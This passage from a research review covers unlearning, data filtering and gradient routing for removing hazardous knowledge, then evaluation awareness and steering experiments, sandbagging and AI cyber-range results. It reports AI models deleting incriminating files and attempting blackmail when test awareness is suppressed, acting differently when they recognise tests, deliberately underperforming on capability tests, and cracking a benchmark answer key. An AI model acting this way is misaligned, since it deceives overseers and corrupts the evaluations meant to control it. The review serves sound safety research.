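which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the false answer. The layer they edited explained 94.7% of the variance in this score. Adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. In layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were even slightly harder to rewrite.

Tracing contributed so little partly because ROME worked almost everywhere. The average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also evidence against the idea that an edit has to happen where the fact is stored, because tracing placed many facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, and edits to those layers still worked. Hase and colleagues also tried other versions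 of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing results were related to edit success in only one of these, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Deeb and Roger's model with the hidden birthdays suggests how this could happen. The first half of the model had learned the birthdays, but changing only the second half stopped it from giving them. Likewise, an edit to one part of a network can override a fact stored in another part without removing it. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was removed, and it is only weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

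*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that locating the mechanism behind a body of knowledge can make unlearning more robust. This is compatible with the results of *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer. Edits in many parts of the network can easily change an answer, but destroying the stored information may still require editing the right place. A test of removal should therefore measure how much knowledge comes back after retraining, compared with unlearning of the same strength spread across the whole network.

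Knowing where a capability is located should help most in removing it when everything the capability needs passes through one small part of the network, as in Nanda and colleagues' addition network. But hazardous biology knowledge consists of many facts, which a language model may store in several places and also use to answer harmless questions.

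## Training a model so that a capability is absent or confined

Developers can limit a model's hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large collection of text. They can leave the hazardous text out, or they can confine most of what the model learns from it to a reserved set of weights that they can delete later. With either method, they do not have to search the finished model for this knowledge.

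### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all of the text. For the others, the researchers filtered out documents about hazardous biology in one or two stages:

1. They compiled a blocklist of scientific terms from papers related to the WMDP biology questions, and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. This caught about 8% of the pretraining documents.
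2. They ran a small classifier, which they had trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, over the flagged documents and put back the ones it rated harmless.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Even the two-stage version took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, they measured the probability a model gave each answer without showing it the other options. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

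| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers shown separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the second format, filtering removed nearly all of the score above chance. In the first, it removed less than half, lowering the score from 18 points above chance to about 10. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this when an attack on the models' activations raised scores in the first format but not in the second. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the public WMDP questions, so the filter prevented only a fairly small amount of knowledge from forming.

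The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, because they thought a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, in which case the higher scores would only mimic a gain in capability.

### Retraining a filtered model

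Che and colleagues undid most of the unlearning in the models they attacked by fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous topics, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

The main safeguard in that comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. Because that text was unrelated to the hazardous topics, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

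The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors and used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together. They do not know how good an attacker's text would have to be.

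### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another language model. They asked each question with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models trained with circuit breaking failed even with the abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

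Whether a filtered model can answer these questions depends on how one defines the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues would not count the success with the abstract, because a prompt that supplies the knowledge is not reasonable by their definition. Harding and Sharadin treat prompts as background conditions, so by their definition the model can answer. Voudouris and colleagues treat the model with the abstract as a different system from the model alone. Their description is the most useful here because it makes clear that the low score applies only to the model alone, and not to a model with a search tool that could supply the same abstract.

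O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when the attacker has to combine twenty papers or would not understand them, since a model that reads well could then help a great deal without having memorised anything. Developers could also use this reading ability by keeping hazardous knowledge in a database and connecting the model to it only for users they trust.

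### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology. One version kept the medical tokens as context but did not train the model to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a blank marker.

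With the stricter version, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. With document filtering, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 as much. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than usual in biology.

Rathi and Radford trained filtered models and a model unlearned with RMU further, until they matched the unfiltered model on medical text. This took 13 times as many tokens for the stricter token filter as for the unlearned model, and 1.5 times as many for the document filter. The document filter's advantage was much smaller than the tenfold one in the biology experiments, although the topic, the comparison method and the measure of recovery all differed. Medicine may also be harder to filter by document because it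 appears in so many texts about other things.

A linear probe separated medical text from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, though it was poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models distinguish tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not. A probe's success at recognising a dangerous topic is therefore poor evidence that a model contains any knowledge about it.

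Filtering can also be combined with training against the capability. *DETER* (2026) adds updates during pretraining that suppress medical ability. Suppression based on whole documents made the ability harder to acquire through later fine-tuning than suppression based on selected tokens did, so the best unit for filtering may not be the best for suppression.

### Directing what each text can change

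Filters also remove useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the hazardous-biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative keeps all of the text but controls which weights learn from it.

In ordinary training, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on the text. If g(v) is the gradient at some part v of the network, their rule is

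g(v) = Σ α(v,u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every part u that takes v as an input. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 for virology texts keeps those texts from changing anything through that connection, though the model still uses the connection to make its predictions.

Shilov and colleagues changed the method to block updates to chosen weights directly, which disturbs the rest of training less. In their version, called selective gradient masking, they set aside a few attention heads and neurons in each layer as deletable weights and divide the text into three groups.

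| Text | While the model makes its predictions | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All weights active | Only the deletable ones |
| Labelled harmless | Deletable weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All |

After training, the developers permanently set the deletable weights to zero. The rest of the network was trained to process harmless text without those weights, so it should lose little besides the dangerous capability.

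### Why missed labels do less damage

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as from any other. With gradient masking, much of what the model learns from such a document still ends up in the deletable weights. An invented example shows why. Suppose the score a model gives to a hazardous fact is a + b, where b comes from the deletable weights and a from the others, and training raises the score until it reaches 10. Labelled texts raise only b, while unlabelled ones raise a and b equally. If the labels miss a share m of the hazardous texts, the final value of a is

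a = 10m / (1 + m).

When the labels miss one text in ten, a ends at 0.9 and b at 9.1, so deleting b leaves a score of 0.9. If the developers had instead filtered out the labelled texts, the missed texts could have raised a to 10, given enough training. With masking, b supplies most of the score, so the missed texts leave little error for a to correct. If the labels miss half the texts, masking leaves a at 3.3.

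Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They saw a version of it when they directed updates for only the word "California" to one position in a model's activations. Afterwards, the words that aligned best with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the weights that remain after deletion. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of it, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. About 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked, whereas with filtering the figure would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to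 64 million weights.

### What deletion costs

In an early test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues directed the updates for 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it briefly on two virology documents. This removed most of the effect of deletion, leaving the loss 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on virology. A rise of 0.18 means the model typically gave the right token about 17% less probability than it did originally.

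The later method did much less damage to the model's other knowledge. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model did as well on general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. They then retrained this model and models made in other ways on biology until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

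| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Trained with masking, deletable weights removed | 350 | 92 million |

Masking is clearly more resistant to relearning than RMU, but its lead over filtering is small and may arise because the masked model is slightly worse at everything, which would slow any relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped a filtered model's training early so that it matched their model's general ability, the two relearned biology at a similar pace in the later stages. Masking thus seems to be about as resistant as filtering, and it also lets developers keep a version with the knowledge intact for trusted users.

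### Removable modules in larger models

In 2026, the approach moved to models with billions of weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module to each MLP block for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. If E₁ is the ordinary block and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, the layer computes

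output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where h is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One trained model can therefore act as 16 different ones. Switching on several modules together did not make the model worse at the subjects it kept.

The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through training an ordinary model predicts that subject equally well. In a first test on children's stories, a model with its module for stories about deadlines switched off scored 0.61, meaning that it predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65. Even filtering a subject perfectly out of the training text can leave a model fairly good at it if the remaining text teaches most of what the subject requires.

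On the four realistic subjects, the modular model closely matched models trained on filtered text, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As its size increased, it fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the text, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the model trained on filtered text scored 0.85. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights, so the evidence is weakest for the largest models. Their retraining attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

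Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, says deleting a module is about as effective as never training on that data. The comparison applies only to results, because the remaining weights had learned from the hazardous text. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let half of the batches on the four subjects update the shared weights as well as the module, because stricter separation makes the model worse at the subjects it is supposed to keep.

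Researchers have also used gradient routing after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), they keep the pretrained weights fixed and direct updates into small add-on modules. They use models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. To their knowledge, these are the largest uses so far. Removing an add-on can undo what the model learned while the add-on was in place, but not what it learned in pretraining.

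### Training history as evidence of absence

Training history can be better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low test score. A network starts with random weights, so any structure behind a capability has to come from training. If nothing in the training could have produced such a structure, the capability is absent. This argument works even if many different structures could support the capability, because nobody needs to list them.

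Filtering training data works best for isolated facts. A model that never trained on any text that depends on a person's birthday meets Deeb and Roger's standard for removal, since its weights cannot contain information about the date. Facts about viruses are harder to isolate, because textbooks, news reports and papers on related viruses all contain some information about them. Even a filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents lets through one in fifty. The data used in any later fine-tuning also matters as much as the pretraining data.

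Filtered models can also serve as controls when researchers evaluate other methods with a relearning test like the one Jain and colleagues ran. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, which researchers can use for this comparison. A developer of a much larger model would have to pay for a second training run to get such a control.

Deleting the module where a model learned a capability is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than never training the model on the relevant data. Developers who delete a module know that most of the relevant updates went there, but they rely on absorption to have kept the capability out of the rest of the network. When the models are small, they can check this by comparing the model with one trained on filtered data. They probably could not do so at full scale, because the method is most useful when training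 separate models on filtered data is too expensive.

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, but they have to rely on the developer for its training history. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, a developer's statement that it filtered the data adds little to the evidence from a low test score.

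### Skills without data of their own

All of these methods require someone to identify the text that teaches the capability. That is possible for the properties of a particular virus, but much harder for a skill such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, which draws on chemistry, general biology and careful reading. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model might learn enough from general biology to help make a biological weapon, and that a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology. They hope that confining a narrower set of abilities to chosen weights would do less harm, but acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge.

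The cybersecurity module illustrates the difference between knowing a subject and having a skill. Roland and colleagues trained it on security research papers, while the main network learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code. Switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but may do much less to its ability to find flaws in programs, which can be learned partly by reading a lot of code. They measured only how well the models predicted text, so they did not test this.

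Filtering seems to work even less well on propensities. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other researchers trained on text with toxic material removed. After safety training, some attacks worked better on these models than on models trained with that material included. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

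More capable models might also recover knowledge that a filter removed, by working out the missing facts from related ones. So far, however, studies by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues have found that filtering held larger models back more than smaller ones. But their largest models had only 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights, and neither study tested whether a model could reconstruct missing knowledge by reasoning at length.

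## Evaluation awareness: an internal representation that changes the result

Filtering and unlearning change what a model has learned. A test result can also depend on whether the model represents its situation as a test, which varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers call such a representation evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. Signs of it include written reasoning that mentions being tested, correct answers when the model is asked whether a conversation came from a test, and patterns in the model's activations.

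Evaluation awareness mainly makes tests of propensity less reliable. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass but could still do harm in real use. A model might also misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* on this possibility.

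### Recognising a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, treat evaluation awareness as a capability and measure it by asking. They gave 12 models transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Its score for the transcript is the average of its answers,

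P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 if the answer points to an evaluation and 0 if it does not. The researchers then calculated how well these scores separate the two kinds of transcript. The AUROC ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, where 50% is chance.

Some of this may reflect writing style. In a separate experiment with real conversations, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). Conversations with Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging.

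A model that recognises a test when asked may not consider the possibility unasked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their measure as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. Spontaneous remarks give a lower bound. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned being evaluated less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

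Training can make such remarks more common without making a model much better at recognising tests. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their rate rose from 20% to 80%, yet AISI found that the finished model was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked. In a September 2025 study of training against scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI also saw stated awareness rise during a training run. Apollo later reported that this kind of reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training for capabilities alone.

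### Suppressing the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Models that say they are in a test rarely do anything harmful in it. Discarding those runs may not remove the effect of this awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers looked for internal representations of unstated awareness and then suppressed them.

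The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On tests for misbehaviour, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. On ordinary documents, feature activity hardly changed. In one set of tests, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the growth there could not have come from the model's remarks about being tested.

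The researchers chose four of these features and six others that seemed related to evaluation awareness. They obtained four more directions from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

To change the model's behaviour they used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. In the notation of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which applies the technique to open models,

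new activation = a + α × c,

where a is the original activation, c is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever c represents. Anthropic's researchers did this at every token, with one direction at a time.

The main test used 100 honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a compliance scan is about to run, and the model can delete files that show its own misconduct. The table gives the results for the main test and two others.

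| Test | Runs with stated awareness | Misaligned actions, intact model | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features of the same strength on the honeypots. This reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so the increase in misaligned actions did not come simply from disturbing the model, at least for the features. The control is less exact for the sentence-pair directions, because the researchers did not match their strength.

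The system card reports a misalignment rate of 0% for the intact model and a maximum of 8–9% across the 14 directions. Most directions produced between 1% and 5%, or nothing. One summary circulated online uses the maximum when it says that removing evaluation awareness raised misalignment from 0% to a more realistic 8%. Choosing the highest of several results exaggerates the effect. If all 14 directions had a true rate of 3% and their results were independent, the highest count out of 100 would typically be about six. Even without this selection, a result of eight in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

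Anthropic's researchers concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. When they suppressed a direction, the finished Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved less on the honeypots than an unaltered Sonnet 4. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training improved behaviour in other ways too.

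The researchers also checked whether the features matter without steering. They ran the early version of the model ten times on each honeypot and excluded the runs in which it mentioned being tested. In the remaining runs, the activity of the four original features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore affect the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of why it misbehaves in some runs and not others.

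### Later models and outside studies

Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its most extreme test scenarios, which include blackmail and attempted murder. The model recognised these tests so often that Anthropic did not trust them to represent its real behaviour, according to a system card passage quoted on Simon Willison's website. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo gave Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model.

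Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on several later models. In Opus 4.6, suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar pattern in that model, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

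Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that stated awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic again describes the effects on behaviour as modest. If this pattern continues, testers who discard runs with stated awareness will have fewer and fewer runs left to score.

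Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar representations in open models. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Nguyen and colleagues used linear probes to detect evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that it grows predictably with scale across four model families. Abdelnabi and Salem, and separately Hua and colleagues, changed safety-related behaviour by steering or ablating related directions.

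Editing a model's written remarks about being tested seems to matter less. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed such remarks in open models' reasoning and found only a limited effect on behaviour. Anthropic left open whether an underlying representation produces both the remarks and the good behaviour, or whether the remarks themselves discourage misbehaviour. The finding favours the first explanation, but only for the open models in that study.

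### The Jacobian lens

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to guess which features represented evaluation awareness. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words related to a model's activations before the model writes anything.

The lens estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect what the model says at that point or later. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

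J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector in layer ℓ at position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. To read an activation vector h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model say.

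The averaging separates a general tendency from an effect that depends on one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "fake" by 0.3 in a text about banknotes, 0.2 in an email and 0.1 in a recipe. The average is 0.2, so the lens links this direction to "fake". If a push in another direction raises the score by 0.6 in the banknote text but lowers it by 0.3 in each of the other two, the average is zero and the lens doesn't link that direction to "fake".

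Barez and colleagues discuss the lens under the heading "Decoding Computational Dispositions". The heading fits because the lens measures what an activation would tend to make the model say in many contexts, even if the model never says it in this one. Like a benchmark score, the measure depends on which cases researchers average over, although Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings do not change when they vary the number of prompts.

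The researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, and "leverage" appeared as the model read about the affair. The researchers then picked 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", and removed their directions from the model's middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

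| Model | Runs with stated awareness | Runs with attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| 28 directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Removing representations that the lens identified changed the outcome of a test, so the lens is relevant to test results. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. The table compares the altered model only with the intact one, so it does not show how much of the change would also occur if 28 unrelated directions were removed. The researchers also chose the tokens from lens readings on the same six prompts, and readings from other scenarios might contain different words.

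The lens can also show signs of a propensity that a model's answers do not reveal. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that earlier training had made prone to cheating on coding tasks. When this model began responding to ordinary requests for code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which it almost never showed for a normal model. The researchers knew how training had changed the model and chose which words to count accordingly. An auditor of a new model would have to decide which words were worrying without that knowledge.

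### What a steered score measures

In the honeypot experiment, suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness led to misaligned actions, while suppressing random directions did not. Something in the related directions therefore helps to prevent those actions. This does not show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use.

The steered score is at most an estimate of what the model does in situations like the honeypots, which are extreme even if the model treats them as real. If one conversation in 10,000 presented a similar opportunity to misbehave and the model took it 8% of the time, it would misbehave in eight conversations per million.

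Steering may also remove more than evaluation awareness. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "fake" appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and again when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug. If the same representation helps a model detect fraud, suppressing it could make the model easier to fool. Anthropic raised a similar possibility, that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and that this may still protect it in real use. Mowshowitz comments that this should not be hard to check. One way would be to measure whether the same directions are active during real attempts at misuse, and whether they affect the model's responses.

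Anthropic also considered whether its directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. If a direction were the average of one for "this is a test" and one for "behave well", suppressing it would weaken both, and misbehaviour would rise even if evaluation awareness had no effect. The researchers thought this unlikely because their sentence pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to encode it, but they could not rule out such mixing.

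Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the run where the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it wrote no deliberation beforehand, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic's researchers suggested that steering might have impaired its reasoning, or led it to take every available action without considering the ethics. The random control makes general damage less likely to explain the overall result, but steering along a particular direction can do specific damage that random directions do not.

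All these problems could make the steered score too high, but it could also be too low if some evaluation awareness survives the steering. Mowshowitz notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness but had less effect on its unstated awareness. Similarly, *No Space Like J-Space* suggests that models may also have an "automatic" awareness that ablation based on the Jacobian lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised computations can bypass the representations their lens finds.

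A model may notice the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added patterns for particular concepts to models' activations and found that the models had a limited ability to report on them. A model that noticed such a change might treat it as another sign of a test. But suppressing a concept may be harder to notice than adding one, so these results do not show that noticing the steering affected the honeypot tests.

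Researchers can check steering more directly on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers can then see whether steering such a model during a test reproduces its known behaviour in real use, much as entering the password shows how much skill a password-locked model has. As with password locks, though, a difference trained in on purpose may be easier to undo than one that arose on its own.

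What the original score got wrong is also a philosophical question. On one view, the model is disposed to delete evidence, and evaluation awareness masks this disposition. On another, the test never supplied the right stimulus, because a model that treats the files as props has no real evidence to delete. On this second view, 0% is a correct result for tests the model recognises, and the mistake is applying it to situations the model treats as real.

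### Effects on capability scores

Evaluation awareness could also lower capability scores. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that a model might hold back on biology or hacking tests if it recognises that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. This would be a natural case of the deliberate underperformance that researchers imitate with password-locked models.

Models can recognise many benchmarks. On a subset of those in *EvalDetectBench*, three leading models gave transcripts an average probability above 0.83 of being from an evaluation. But a model that recognises a test may still try to do well on it, as most students do in an exam. There is much less evidence that recognition changes capability scores than that it changes misbehaviour.

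*GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally underperformed on purpose on certain capability tests, such as biology trivia, without being told to. Occasional underperformance would hardly change an average score. For example, a model that normally gets 70% right but deliberately fails 2% of the questions it could answer would score 68.6%. It would matter more if the model underperformed mainly on the most dangerous questions.

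In another case, the effect on scores was the opposite. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that during BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information online, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being evaluated and cracked the answer key. Anthropic later found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways and marked them wrong, which lowered its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

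A more direct experiment would suppress evaluation awareness during a capability test and compare the score with scores under random steering. A clearly higher score with awareness suppressed would suggest that the model had been holding back. A score that didn't rise would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, as in the noise experiments on locked models.

This risk probably depends on the kind of test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarizes the research on the lens, reports that removing all of the strongest representations the lens finds left performance on multiple-choice questions roughly unchanged but reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing. Removing a few words would do much less damage, but the words and fragments deleted in the blackmail study included "experiment" and "testing", which a model might need to plan laboratory work or look for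 flaws in software.

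## Cyberattack capability in frontier models

A model could deliberately underperform on a hacking test, but the leading models of 2026 did so well on AISI's tests that the institute began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure them. Researchers have learned a good deal from such tests about what these models can achieve in a cyberattack, but they have published far less about how the networks do it.

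### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests models' cyber capabilities with narrow tasks, which each require a specific skill on a self-contained target, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and complete a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

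The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

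| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short |
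| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

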